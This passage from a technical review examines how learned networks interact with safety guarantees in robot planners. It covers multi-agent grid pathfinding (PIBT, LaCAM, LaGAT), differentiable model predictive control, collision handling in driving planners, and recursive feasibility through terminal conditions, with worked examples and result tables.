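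To see how much this mattered, they added noise by multiplying each distance by a random factor between 1 − K/100 and 1, where K is the noise level in percent. PIBT failed completely at 10%. LaCAM still produced solutions at that level, but they were about 100 times as costly as normal. It performed reasonably at 6%, but its solutions were much worse at 7%. MAGAT, which does not use these distances, did better than both from 7% upwards.

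Such a low threshold is plausible because a step in the right direction reduces the distance to the goal by only 1. For a robot 30 cells from its goal, a 7% error can change a cell's value by 2.1, so a step backwards can look better than a step forwards.

A cruder error had a similar effect. When Manhattan distances, which ignore obstacles, replaced the true distances, PIBT solved none of the 50-robot instances. LaCAM solved all of them, but the average path per robot grew from about 26 steps to 132. With 300 robots, the average grew from about 41 steps to 617.

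These errors only changed the order of the preference lists, so they could not cause a collision. This makes the test a good model of what happens when a learned cost is slightly wrong. A network that estimates distances to within 10% would be accurate by most standards, yet a solver that relied on it could produce plans that are safe but of no practical use. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that networks that choose actions directly might be most useful where exact distances cannot practically be computed, such as on partly unknown maps or for robots whose heading and speed matter.

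### LaGAT overrides the network when a robot gets stuck

In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a network could improve on the best search-based solver. Their planner, LaGAT, runs LaCAM with preferences from an improved version of the MAGAT network. They trained this network to imitate lacam3's solutions to 21,000 practice problems, then trained it for another four to eight hours on 1,000 problems from the map where it would be used. The need to train on each map is less of a restriction in warehouses, because their layouts rarely change.

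Drawing actions at random keeps robots from repeating themselves, but it also makes them take worse actions, which raises the solution cost. LaGAT therefore ranks actions strictly by probability and handles the resulting loops separately. Whenever the search generates a new joint position, LaGAT compares it with the last few positions on the route, usually fewer than three. It treats a robot as stuck if the robot is not at its goal, is in the same cell as before, and has the same robots in the same neighbouring cells. The search then returns to the earlier position and tries again, ranking that robot's moves by ordinary distance.

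When LaGAT returns, it also discards the constraints it had built up there, which could make the search incomplete. The constraints record which joint moves the search has tried, so if LaGAT could discard them without limit, it might start over forever and never reach the one move that leads to a solution.

Jain and colleagues prove that this can't happen. LaCAM is complete for any preferences, so it stays complete when a robot switches from learned to ordinary preferences. Each time LaGAT discards the constraints at a joint position, it adds at least one robot to that position's list of robots that use ordinary preferences, and no robot ever leaves the list. With 128 robots, LaGAT can therefore discard the constraints at most 128 times at any one position. After that, the search works through all the remaining moves as usual.

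LaGAT and lacam3 ran under the same 30-second limit, and both used any time left after finding a first solution to improve it by replanning small groups of robots. On crowded warehouse, maze and room maps, LaGAT took longer to find a first solution, but that solution was much better than lacam3's, and LaGAT's solution was still better at the deadline. On a map with dense random obstacles and the largest number of robots, LaGAT solved 30 of 32 instances (93.75%) and lacam3 solved 24 (75%). With so few instances, the exact gap is uncertain.

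LaGAT lost its advantage on large, open maps. There, lacam3 found nearly optimal solutions immediately, while LaGAT's first solutions were slightly worse, and their final solutions were about equally good. The network's input covers only a limited area around each robot, and an open map has little congestion for it to prevent. Jain and colleagues recommend LaGAT for small maps, around 20 by 20 cells, with many obstacles and many robots.

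Preferences can also be improved without a network. *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Arita and Okumura, 2025) has LaCAM plan a short tentative path for each robot at every search step, typically 5 to 20 moves long, with a penalty for collisions with the other tentative paths. PIBT then puts the first cell of each robot's path at the top of that robot's preference list. This cut solution cost by up to half compared with the original LaCAM, usually with a few extra seconds of computing even for 1,000 robots. Because the tentative paths affect only the preference lists, LaCAM also stays complete here. The planner also reverses the preferences of a robot that has to trade places with another in a narrow corridor, so that it backs away from its goal, as A has to do in the example.

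### Learned priority orders in a warehouse

Zheng and colleagues at MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic used a network to choose the order in which robots plan under prioritized planning, the one-at-a-time routing described earlier. Unlike PIBT, this solver plans each path many steps ahead, so when B plans first in the corridor, it can detect that cell 1 is a trap for A and the bay is not. When A plans first, the solver still finds no path for B.

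The planner, RL-RH-PP, works in rounds. In each round, the network takes every robot's shortest path to its upcoming goals as input and builds an order one robot at a time. In the main tests, it proposed five orders per round. The solver planned the next 20 steps with each order and kept the one with the shortest paths, counting a heavy penalty for every robot left without a path. The robots then drove five steps before the next round. The network was trained with reinforcement learning, which penalized distance still to travel, robots that stood still, and orders that left robots without a path.

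In simulation, learned orders gave on average 25% more throughput than random ones at almost the same computing time, but the gain varied widely. It was about 3% with 80 robots on a map modeled on an Amazon warehouse and five orders per round, and about 80% with 120 robots on a more cramped, Symbotic-style map and a single order per round. The table shows results for the Symbotic-style map with five orders per round. Deliveries are per robot over 800 steps, and the last two columns give the share of rounds in which even the best order left some robot without a path.

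| Robots | Deliveries, random orders | Deliveries, learned orders | Rounds with a missing path, random | Rounds with a missing path, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 83% | 34% |
| 100 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 97% | 84% |
| 120 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 99% | 97% |

Random orders are a weak baseline, so the comparison with other solvers is more informative. With 120 robots on this map, the winner of a 2023 robot routing competition made 10.1 deliveries per robot, about 11% fewer than RL-RH-PP, and PIBT made only 2.7. With 80 robots, a method that searches over priority orders made 20.8 deliveries per robot, more than RL-RH-PP. With 120 robots, it made only 1.8 because it could no longer finish within its one-second limit.

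The last two columns matter more for safety. With 120 robots, planning in the chosen order left some robots without a path in almost every round. The planner then let the remaining robots follow their shortest paths, ignoring the other robots, and a separate repair step removed the collisions. At each time step, the repair goes through the robots in random order and replaces conflicting moves with waiting. So in the most crowded tests, collision avoidance relied on the repair in nearly every round, not just on prioritized planning.

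Like PIBT, the repair is safe because robots are always allowed to wait. Zheng and colleagues describe it as purely a safety measure that does not guarantee progress, completeness or an end to deadlocks. If each robot in a loop needs the next one's cell, the robots may stall or keep circling without colliding. The team says such deadlocks were uncommon in its tests.

The network learned something about avoiding jams. It gave high priority to robots deep inside congested areas, and robots near the edge backed away from their own goals to let them out. In one test, the planner used random priority orders until a jam had formed and then switched to the network. Deliveries recovered, although the network had not been trained specifically to clear existing jams.

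### Planners that remember who has waited

A robot that plans only a few steps at a time can return to the same bad position. PIBT, CS-PIBT and RL-RH-PP all have this weakness, whether or not they use a neural network. A complete search from start to goal avoids it, but takes longer and must be rerun whenever the goals change.

The doctoral thesis *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies* (Veerapaneni, 2026) shows that a planner with memory can be complete even if it looks only a short way ahead. One of its planners looks a single step ahead but stores penalties for groups of robots that have got stuck, so a position they keep returning to is penalized more and more. This planner solved small, congested problems that established searches over whole paths could not. The thesis also extends the approach to learned policies.

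In *PRIMAL3* (August 2026), He, Duhan and colleagues add memory to the collision shield. They note that when PIBT starts afresh at every step, it keeps no record of which robots have been waiting, so the same ones can lose out repeatedly. Their version counts how long each robot has gone without reaching its goal and adds that count to a priority from the network and a term for the remaining distance. In the corridor, the count wouldn't favor either robot because A and B have been waiting equally long, so the other two terms would have to break the deadlock.

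With 64 robots in a maze, the new priorities and preference lists raised the success rate from ordinary PIBT's 88% to 93.5%. Larger fleets on maps with random obstacles did better still. With 10,000 robots, every robot reached its goal in 95% of runs. The best earlier learned method, from *Pairwise Is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026), did so in 25%. He et al. also completed a single run with 100,000 robots.

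PRIMAL3 uses lacam3 as a teacher during training but does no search when the robots drive, so it has PIBT's collision guarantee but not LaCAM's completeness. The difference is clearest in crowded mazes. With 128 robots, nearly all reached their goals, but only about half the runs ended with every robot at its goal. Search-based solvers did better there, with 30 seconds to plan each problem centrally.

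He and colleagues also tested PRIMAL3 with eight real robots, first on a 10-by-10 grid and then on a larger grid shared with 92 simulated robots. Both runs succeeded, with a separate controller turning each grid move into motion. PIBT's guarantee covers only the grid moves, so whether real robots keep in step with them depends on that controller.

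## Predictive control and driving planners with a learned objective

In model predictive control (MPC), a network supplies numbers for the solver's objective, whereas on a grid it can only reorder a short list of moves. The MPC plan usually changes smoothly as these numbers change, so engineers can calculate how a small change in the network's output would alter the robot's next action and use the result to train the network. The calculation takes the constraints into account, but training does not change them.

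The numbers are usually weights and targets. In AC-SMPC, the corridor planner of Wu and colleagues, the cost of one predicted step has the following form, written here for a single state variable and a single input:

Q·(x − r − p)² + R·(u − r′ − p′)².

Here x is the predicted state, u is the input, r and r′ are reference values derived from a coarse path to the goal, and p and p′ are offsets that move the target. The network sets Q, R and the offsets at every control step. A larger Q makes the robot follow the path more closely, and a larger R keeps its acceleration and turning closer to their reference values. An offset can move the target forward so the robot speeds up to pass through a gap that is about to close.

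### Differentiating through the solver

Let z be the whole plan, meaning all predicted states and inputs, and let w be the numbers from the network. The solver minimizes J(z; w) subject to f(z) = 0, which is the model, and g(z) ≤ 0, which contains the constraints. Only J depends on w. Apart from degenerate cases, the best plan satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

∇J(z; w) + ∇f(z)ᵀν + ∇g(z)ᵀλ = 0,
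f(z) = 0,
λᵢ gᵢ(z) = 0 for every constraint i,
with g(z) ≤ 0 and λ ≥ 0.

The first line means that, to first order, no allowed change to the plan lowers the cost, because the gradients of the model and the constraints, weighted by the Lagrange multipliers in ν and λ, cancel the gradient of the cost. The third line means that a constraint's multiplier can be nonzero only if the plan is at that constraint's limit.

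Now collect the three equations into one system K(s, w) = 0, where s = (z, ν, λ). If w changes slightly, s has to change with it so that the system still equals zero. Differentiating both sides gives

(∂K/∂s)(ds/dw) + ∂K/∂w = 0, so ds/dw = −(∂K/∂s)⁻¹ ∂K/∂w.

This is implicit differentiation, which needs the finished solution but not the steps the solver took to find it. Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, derive the gradient for a general MPC problem in which the learned numbers may enter anywhere. If the learned numbers enter only the cost, the terms for the model and the constraints vanish. The constraints still influence the gradient, because ∂K/∂s contains them.

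In a one-variable example, a robot starts at 0 and must not pass 8. It chooses its stopping position x by minimizing a(x − 10)² + x² subject to x ≤ 8. The first term penalizes distance from a target at 10, with the weight a supplied by the network, and the second penalizes distance travelled. The KKT conditions are 2a(x − 10) + 2x + λ = 0 and λ(x − 8) = 0. If a is below 4, the robot stops short of the limit, so λ is 0 and x = 10a/(1 + a). Differentiating the first condition with respect to a then gives dx/da = (10 − x)/(1 + a). At a = 1, the robot stops at 5 and dx/da is 2.5.

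Suppose stopping at 7 works best in the long run, so the training loss is (x − 7)². Its slope with respect to a is 2 × (5 − 7) × 2.5 = −10, so training raises a. In a real planner, the chain rule also includes the derivative of a with respect to the network's internal weights.

### When the derivative exists

If a is above 4 in the example, the robot stops at 8, so small changes in a have no effect. A network that starts at a = 6 sends the robot too far, but its gradient is zero, so training cannot correct it. At a = 4 there is no derivative, because the slope jumps from 0.4 to 0.

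Wu and colleagues give three conditions for the derivative to exist. The cost must curve upwards in every direction, which makes the best plan unique. The constraints the plan touches must be linearly independent, so that none repeats the others. Each of these constraints must also have a positive multiplier (strict complementarity). The example breaks this last condition at a = 4, where the robot just reaches the limit but λ = 4a − 16 = 0. During training, Wu and colleagues leave out recorded steps where the active constraints are irregular or the problem has no finite solution.

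Zhang and colleagues smooth out the jump instead. They replace the condition λᵢ gᵢ(z) = 0 with λᵢ·(−gᵢ(z)) = κ for a small positive κ, which is equivalent to adding a cost that grows to infinity as the plan approaches a constraint. With κ = 1 and a = 6, the robot in the example stops at about 7.89 and the slope is about 0.04, which is small but allows training to lower a. The smoothed plan also stays strictly inside the limit.

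In their own demonstration, they learned one tracking weight for a moving mass with limited acceleration. With enough smoothing, gradient descent reached the best weight, 1.1, from starting values of both 0.1 and 10, but with less it stalled.

A missing or inaccurate derivative can ruin the learning, but it cannot move a hard constraint.

### How AC-SMPC keeps the robot clear of obstacles

AC-SMPC extends actor-critic MPC (AC-MPC), an earlier design for agile flight. An actor network sets the MPC cost, and a critic network learns to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. According to Wu and colleagues, AC-MPC has no constraints that keep the robot's full outline clear of obstacles and walls, and they added these in AC-SMPC.

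Each actor update takes a recorded step, solves its final MPC problem again with the actor's current weights and the recorded constraint data, and uses the critic to score the new first action. The gradient of that score passes back through the KKT conditions to the actor. The reward covers progress, elapsed time, smooth inputs and how the run ends, while the constraints handle clearance.

The obstacle constraints use the fact that two convex shapes do not overlap if a straight line separates the corners of one from the corners of the other. For each obstacle and each predicted moment, the planner considers lines parallel to the edges of either shape. It chooses the direction with the widest gap at the robot's expected position, places the line against the obstacle, and requires every corner of the robot to stay on the other side, at least a safety distance from the line. For example, if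 an obstacle starts at 2 m and the safety distance is 0.1 m, a robot approaching from the left must keep every corner at or below 1.9 m. Further constraints keep every corner of the robot inside the walls.

A corner's position depends on the sine and cosine of the robot's heading, which would make the problem nonconvex. The planner therefore uses a linear approximation around an expected trajectory and widens the margin to allow for the error. This leaves a convex quadratic problem that can be solved quickly.

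However, each line rules out everything behind it, including free space beside the obstacle. With obstacles and walls on several sides, the lines and margins may leave no permitted position even where the robot would fit. Wu and colleagues therefore allow the capped slack described earlier.

### What the AC-SMPC experiments found

The simulated robot was a pentagon with a top speed of 2.2 m/s. It moved through a narrow channel with two obstacles that moved back and forth, and planned eight steps of 0.2 seconds ahead. Wu and colleagues first compared learned weights with a fixed cost, using 20 slightly different starting states in one scene. With the fixed cost, the robot reached the goal in 35% of runs and spent about half its time almost stationary. With learned weights, it always reached the goal and was almost stationary 18% of the time. Mean elapsed time fell from 12.28 to 9.44 seconds,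 but the arrival rate is the better comparison because the fixed-cost mean presumably includes runs that never finished.

A second experiment varied the obstacles' timing in four ways and compared several planners. Negative clearance means the robot's true outline overlapped something.

| Planner | Arrived | Collided | Smallest clearance | Mean travel time when it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-SMPC, exact outline | 4 of 4 | 0 | 5.4 cm | 6.35 s |
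| AC-SMPC, outline too small | 1 of 4 | 3 | −5.7 cm | 5.40 s |
| AC-SMPC, outline too large | 2 of 4 | 0 | 5.4 cm | 7.30 s |
| AC-MPC with a collision penalty | 0 of 4 | 4 | −0.1 cm | – |
| MPPI | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2.1 cm | 13.15 s |
| MPC-D-CBF | 3 of 4 | 1 | −1.7 cm | 8.65 s |

MPPI, which tries many random input sequences and blends the better ones, also avoided collisions but took twice as long. MPC-D-CBF also uses constraints, which limit how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, but it collided once. The variant with the undersized outline collided three times, although it used the same solver and the same kind of constraints as the successful version. Its plans satisfied constraints that described a smaller robot.

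The penalty version's deepest overlap was about a millimetre, which fits the earlier algebra for quadratic penalties. A little extra padding might have prevented these four collisions. The penalty version did no better in the 20-trial test reported earlier.

Without the separating lines, the robot collided in 5 of 5 trials, and without the wall constraints, it crossed a boundary in 3 of 5. Without slack, it never hit anything, but the problem became infeasible in 14 of 20 trials and the robot reached the goal in only 6. With slack, it reached the goal in all 20 trials without a violation, so the hard constraints had made the problem infeasible in situations that the robot could get through safely.

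These samples are small. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and zero in 4 with a rate of up to about 53%. The planner also had the obstacles' exact future motion over its whole horizon, which no robot has for people. Wu and colleagues leave uncertain obstacle motion to future work.

They also ran the planner on a real wheeled robot. Two other robots acted as moving obstacles and shared their positions over the network. One update took 184.6 milliseconds on average. With the 200-millisecond period used in the simulations, that would leave a margin of about 15 milliseconds, but the slowest updates matter more than the average for staying within the period.

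### Looser constraints in training than in use

Solving an optimization problem for every training example is expensive. Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, avoid it by never solving the MPC problem inside a gradient step. Their method works as follows:

1. The humanoid walks under its current MPC controller while the software records states, actions and costs.
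2. For each sampled moment, the software adds up the costs that actually followed, counting later ones less.
3. It then feeds the recorded actions into the MPC's own model, starting from the same state, and adds up the costs that the MPC would have predicted.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared difference between the two totals.

The replayed motion can violate a constraint in the model even if the real motion did not, because the model is approximate. A hard constraint has no useful value in that case, so Cai and colleagues add a penalty for the violation to the predicted total. After training, they drop the penalty and give the solver hard constraints, including joint limits and a minimum distance between the feet.

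A penalty used only in training does not weaken the safety argument, because the deployed solver does not include it. The paper also concludes that hard constraints at deployment ensure both feasibility and safety, but feasibility does not follow. In AC-SMPC, hard constraints left the solver without a plan in 14 of 20 trials.

Besides the cost, the method learns factors that scale how strongly the forces at the feet change the body's predicted momentum. These factors are part of the model, so they affect which plans are feasible. For example, one constraint requires a standing foot to stay still, and whether a plan satisfies it depends on the body's predicted motion. If the factors are wrong, the solver could accept a step in which the real foot slips. Fixing the factors and learning only the cost weights would restore the first premise of the safety claim.

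In simulation, Cai and colleagues pushed and twisted a Unitree G1 humanoid as it walked and compared the learned controller with a hand-tuned one. Over six trials, the learned controller reduced mean settling time after a push from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds and peak error by 4.8%. Overall tracking error fell by only about 1%. The weights on the final state of the plan rose sharply during training, which partly makes up for the short horizon because a plan that ends in a bad state is now penalized more heavily.

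Zhang and colleagues keep the solver in the training loop but speed up training by using a graphics processor and an algorithm that needs only one solve for each recorded step. They also relax the inequality constraints during training, because otherwise a change in the network could leave the solver unable to find a plan. On a simulated racing task, training took 7 minutes, compared with 5.35 hours for a standard algorithm that solved each step repeatedly.

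A learned cost was then tested on a full-size Lexus LC 500, on an oval course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The network had trained in simulation with random puddles that neither it nor the MPC could observe. The car completed all four trials with the learned weights, but spun out in all four trials with fixed, hand-tuned weights in the same kind of MPC, although it approached the puddle at a similar speed. The learned weights on turning rate and sideways sliding were about 100 times as large as the hand-tuned ones.

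Here the cost provided the safety margin that people usually expect from the constraints. The MPC's model did not include the puddle, so the solver checked the constraints on a predicted car with more grip than the real one. Heavy weights on sliding kept the car far enough from its grip limit to stay under control despite that error. A learned cost could presumably also remove this margin, since a network trained only on dry roads could learn to drive close to the limit, where a small error in the model matters most.

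### Driving planners that make collision a cost

Driving planners often combine a learned cost with a conventional optimizer, as AC-SMPC does, but in several well-known designs the optimizer has no constraint against collisions.

*Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner from Uber with 30 cost terms. One term is the predicted probability that a trajectory overlaps an obstacle, and another penalizes coming too close to one. Training sets the weights of both by comparing the planner's choices with those of careful human drivers. The planner discards trajectories only if they exceed physical limits, such as the car's maximum acceleration. An optimizer with no hard constraints then refines the chosen trajectory.

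They tested it on 5,500 difficult recorded scenarios. The planned path overlapped an obstacle within three seconds in 0.826% of them, or about 45. Excluding failures of perception or prediction, where the car had not detected the obstacle or had predicted that it would stay clear, reduces the figure to 0.34%, or about 19 scenarios. In those, the planner apparently chose a path even though its inputs predicted an overlap. Either other costs outweighed the overlap or every available path had one. A hard constraint would have made the planner choose a different path in the first case and report a failure in the second.

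*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents DIPP. A network predicts how nearby road users will move and proposes an initial plan, which an optimizer then improves. Training compares the optimized plan with what a human driver did and passes the error back through the optimizer to the predictions, the initial plan and the cost weights.

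DIPP's optimizer, Gauss–Newton, minimizes a sum of squares and accepts no constraints. The paper acknowledges that stopping at a red light should be a hard constraint but uses a penalty instead. Collision avoidance is also a penalty, which is zero beyond a safe distance ε and grows with the shortfall inside it. Both penalties have a fixed weight of 10, while the learned weights range from 0.014 to 3.23. The optimizer can still accept a violation if that reduces the other terms enough, so the large weights don't ensure that the constraints are satisfied, although the paper says they do. The only condition that every DIPP plan meets, whatever the network outputs, is the simple model of how a car steers and accelerates.

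The penalty is nevertheless strong. With the learned weights and a speed limit of 10 m/s, coming 0.39 m inside the safe distance at one checked moment adds about 7.6 to the objective, as much as standing still for the full five-second horizon. Since ε is the combined length of both vehicles plus a gap, a shortfall of 0.39 m is still far from contact. To save time, however, the planner applies the safety cost at only ten points. The last two are a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. Replanning every tenth of a second reduces this problem, because the checks are closer together in the near future.

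DIPP collided in 5 of 100 replayed traffic scenes. When it received the true future paths of the other road users instead of predictions, 6 runs failed, so better prediction alone would not have removed the failures. The replayed vehicles could not react, and some may have driven into DIPP's car because it was slower than the original human driver. The test therefore can't show how many collisions a hard constraint would have prevented.

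The optimizer did help a great deal. Two networks that imitated human drivers without an optimizer completed none of the 100 scenes and collided in 40 and 42 of them. The learned cost also helped, since using hand-tuned weights instead raised DIPP's failures from 5 to 13. Starting the optimizer from a fixed guess instead of the network's plan raised them to 17.

*DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) replaces the continuous optimizer with a search over a tree of candidate trajectories. It predicts how other road users would respond to each candidate. The planner removes candidates that the car could not physically drive and ranks the rest by a learned cost. For a vehicle at distance d metres, the collision term is exp(−0.2d²), which is about 0.45 at 2 m and never exceeds 1. A network sets the weight of this term for each situation, so a bad output could reduce the weight to almost nothing.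 DIPP, by contrast, kept its collision weight out of training.

DTPP collided in 2.5% of 200 simulated scenarios. The planner it was based on collided in 10% when other vehicles did not react and 6.5% when they did. Learning a cost made this planner safer on average. The step that removes undrivable candidates could also remove those that overlap a vehicle's predicted position, which would make collision avoidance a hard constraint with respect to the predictions. The planner would then need a fallback for when no candidates remained.

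These designs, together with the neural motion planner of Zeng and colleagues, which clips its learned cost, date from 2019 to 2023. Penalties keep the whole planner differentiable without the conditions that KKT derivatives need, and a probability-weighted cost can account for unlikely futures without making the vehicle stop for all of them. But the safety claim for learned costs does not cover collisions in any of these planners, however low their collision rates are.

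### Recent planners that write collision as a constraint

In *A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization* (November 2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Tongji University observe that planners like DIPP do not explicitly guarantee hard safety constraints. To address this, their formulation includes minimum distances, lane boundaries and a speed limit as inequalities that every trajectory must satisfy.

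However, these inequalities only shape the training loss, and no solver enforces them when the car drives. A network outputs steering and acceleration, and a vehicle model turns them into a trajectory. During training, each constraint adds a weighted penalty to the loss, and a second update step tunes the weight alongside the network. The weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but the true multiplier varies between traffic scenes, so a weight tuned over a whole dataset cannot match it in every scene. By the definitions used here, the method is a purely learned planner trained with soft constraints.

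The module corrects trajectories from another driving network. On 6,019 test samples, it reduced collisions from 49 to 11 and lane-boundary violations from 17 to 3. The three remaining violations contradict the abstract's claim that the method ensures strict compliance with road boundaries.

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a solver constraints to enforce, including a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s, a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², and a minimum distance of 10 m to the vehicle in front. The distance constraint is nonconvex, so a convex solver cannot use it exactly as written, and any guarantee depends on how the planner approximates it.

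The planner handles other obstacles with a function φ, fitted to recordings of human driving. φ is low for movements that resemble what the drivers did, and the planner permits a movement only if φ is at most 0.05, so learning changes the feasible set. Because φ can only remove plans, it cannot weaken the rule about the vehicle in front. But φ is the only constraint that covers parked cars and pedestrians, so if it is low enough for a movement that hits one, the solver will allow that movement.

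DRIVE reports a violation rate of 0.0% for the learned constraint φ. This rate measures how often φ exceeds its threshold. The solver already enforces that threshold, so the result confirms only that the solver works. Testing whether φ describes obstacles correctly would require counting actual overlaps with them.

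## Whether the solver can still find a safe plan

The one-line proof covers a single call to the solver, but the controller must replan a fraction of a second later from whatever state the first action led to. Replanning succeeds only if a permitted plan still exists and the solver finds it in time. The learned cost affects whether this happens because it helps determine which states the machine reaches.

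### A car that brakes too late

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a parked truck. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m and four seconds to stop. Its planner looks one second ahead, and its only safety constraint is that the car must not reach the truck within that second.

When the truck is 30 m away, driving on at full speed satisfies the constraint, because the car covers only 20 m in a second. One second later the truck is 10 m away. Even with full braking, the car would travel 17.5 m over the next second, so no plan satisfies the constraint and the solver reports failure. The collision was already unavoidable at 30 m, but it was beyond the horizon, so every plan the solver had returned until then satisfied the constraint.

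With the same constraints and solver, the learned cost can determine whether the car is able to stop in time. Suppose the car is 60 m from the truck and moving at 20 m/s. A cost that rewards speed keeps it at 20 m/s past the point 40 m from the truck, where it had to start braking. A cost that favors low speeds might slow it to 4 m/s over 38.4 m, leaving 21.6 m to the truck. The car can stop from 4 m/s in 0.8 seconds, so the one-second check covers the whole stop. Slowing to 10 m/s would not be enough by itself, because stopping from that speed takes two seconds.

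A hand-written cost can cause the same failure. Kostelac and colleagues note that fixed tuning can make an MPC problem infeasible, but they also say that tuning the controller with reinforcement learning carries this risk.

### Requiring room to stop

The usual remedy is a terminal condition, an extra hard constraint on the last state of every plan. Here, the car must end the plan with at least its stopping distance left before the truck. If p and v are the car's position and speed at the end of the plan and D is the truck's position, the condition is p + v²/10 ≤ D. The table shows the solver's output for a car at 20 m/s.

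| Distance to truck | One-second check only | With terminal condition | Impact speed if the car brakes fully from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Plan exists | Plan exists | No impact |
| 40 m | Plan exists | Plan exists | No impact |
| 30 m | Plan exists | No plan | 10.0 m/s |
| 18 m | Plan exists | No plan | 14.8 m/s |
| 10 m | No plan | No plan | 17.3 m/s |

A planner that uses the terminal condition from the start never reaches the last three rows. Suppose the solver has found a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that satisfies everything, and the car applies u(0). For the next solve, take the unused actions u(1), …, u(N−1) and add one step of full braking, lasting Δ seconds. The reused actions still satisfy the constraints because they did so in the old plan. During the added step, the car moves forward by vΔ − 2.5Δ². Its stopping distance changes from v²/10 to

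(v − 5Δ)²/10 = v²/10 − vΔ + 2.5Δ².

The stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the car moves forward, so p + v²/10 stays the same and the new plan also meets the terminal condition. (If the car comes to rest partway through the step, it stays there.) A permitted plan therefore exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

This property is called recursive feasibility. As in the theorem of Dogan and colleagues, it holds for any learned cost because the proof does not use the cost. The solver can also choose a different plan from the one in the proof. With a cost that rewards speed, it would hold 20 m/s until the truck was 40 m away and then brake as hard as possible, so a real planner would add a margin.

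*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same argument for MPC in general, with a fixed terminal controller in place of braking. The argument assumes an exact model and constraints that do not change. Disturbances, errors in the estimated state, changing constraints and solves that stop before finishing need further analysis.

Constraints often change around people. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of the car, the rest of the old plan is no longer permitted, however good the cost was. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, point out that proving the solver can still find a safe plan then requires an assumption about the surroundings. The standard assumption is that the planner is given regions that will contain each obstacle at each future moment,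 which tends to make the robot overcautious.

In their design, the terminal set contains all states whose terminal cost, the cost of the plan's last state, is below a threshold. A network that adjusted this cost would unintentionally change which plans are allowed, so a designer would have to define the set with a separate, fixed function. The proof that the robot converges to its reference path is more fragile. It requires the terminal cost to fall at least as fast as the cost of each step accumulates, and a network that changes the step cost can violate that requirement. The robot would then still have a permitted plan at every step but might never settle onto its path.

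Training a network to recognize dangerous final states and adding its estimate to the cost does not rule those states out. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), which learns such a terminal value, states that it does not enforce a terminal set and that any hard terminal set remains a separate constraint. In the braking example, a learned value could heavily penalize a plan that ends 10 m from the truck at 20 m/s, but a large enough reward for speed would outweigh the penalty.

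Recent driving planners often have no terminal condition. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) train a network to set the weights and targets of an MPC that plans one second ahead. Its constraints for road edges and other vehicles all have slack, and the published problem has no terminal condition. With their braking limit of 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs five seconds and 50 m to stop, so the network has to set speed targets that start the braking well before the constraints require it.

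The network learned to do this by imitating a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. On scenes from a dataset that neither had trained on, the larger version's collision and off-road rates totaled 0.046 per vehicle, compared with 0.059 for the original policy. On simulated town maps the two were about equal, at 0.053 and 0.052. The constraints helped in unfamiliar scenes, but the rates are far from zero. The results do not show how many failures a longer horizon or a terminal condition would have prevented.

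### What invariant sets and backup plans cost

The states with p + v²/10 ≤ D form a control-invariant set, because a car that starts in the set can always stay in it by braking. Any control-invariant set that lies within the constraints can serve as a terminal condition, and the proof works the same way.

The choice of terminal set determines how cautious the planner is. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that the smallest set is a single resting point, and that a smaller set leaves fewer starting states from which any plan exists. If every one-second plan for the car had to end at a standstill, the solver would reject any speed above 5 m/s, even on an empty road. The stopping-distance rule allows any speed as long as there is enough room to stop.

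Larger sets are harder to compute. The car has two state variables, and its set has a short formula. Most machines have no such formula, so a numerical method has to examine a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and ten give 10^20.

With a backup policy, the software doesn't need a grid to map the whole safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a small, provably invariant base set and a backup policy that tries to reach it. A state counts as safe if the backup policy, simulated from that state, reaches the base set within a fixed time T without breaking a constraint. For the car, the backup policy is full braking and the base set is standing still short of the truck. The software simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions that keep the backup available.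 The backup policy's own action always qualifies, so at least one action is always permitted.

Yun and colleagues use this set to correct the actions of a learned policy, but the same kind of set could serve as a terminal condition in MPC. They also train the backup policy. A badly trained backup shrinks the safe set, because its simulated runs fail to reach the base set, but it cannot make an unsafe state count as safe. This guarantee relies on the simulation matching the machine, and their proof assumes known dynamics without disturbances.

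Their experiments measured how much tracking accuracy is lost to caution. In one, a simulated vehicle had to stay in a lane while following a reference path that deliberately left it. The average sideways error was 0.97 m with a hand-designed backup policy and 0.53 m with a learned one, and neither version left the lane in any run. In another, a simulated quadrotor flew a loop under a height limit. With the learned backup, it could recover from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60% with the hand-designed one, and its position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. Much of the error in the hand-designed versions therefore came from an unnecessarily weak backup rather than from the safety limits.

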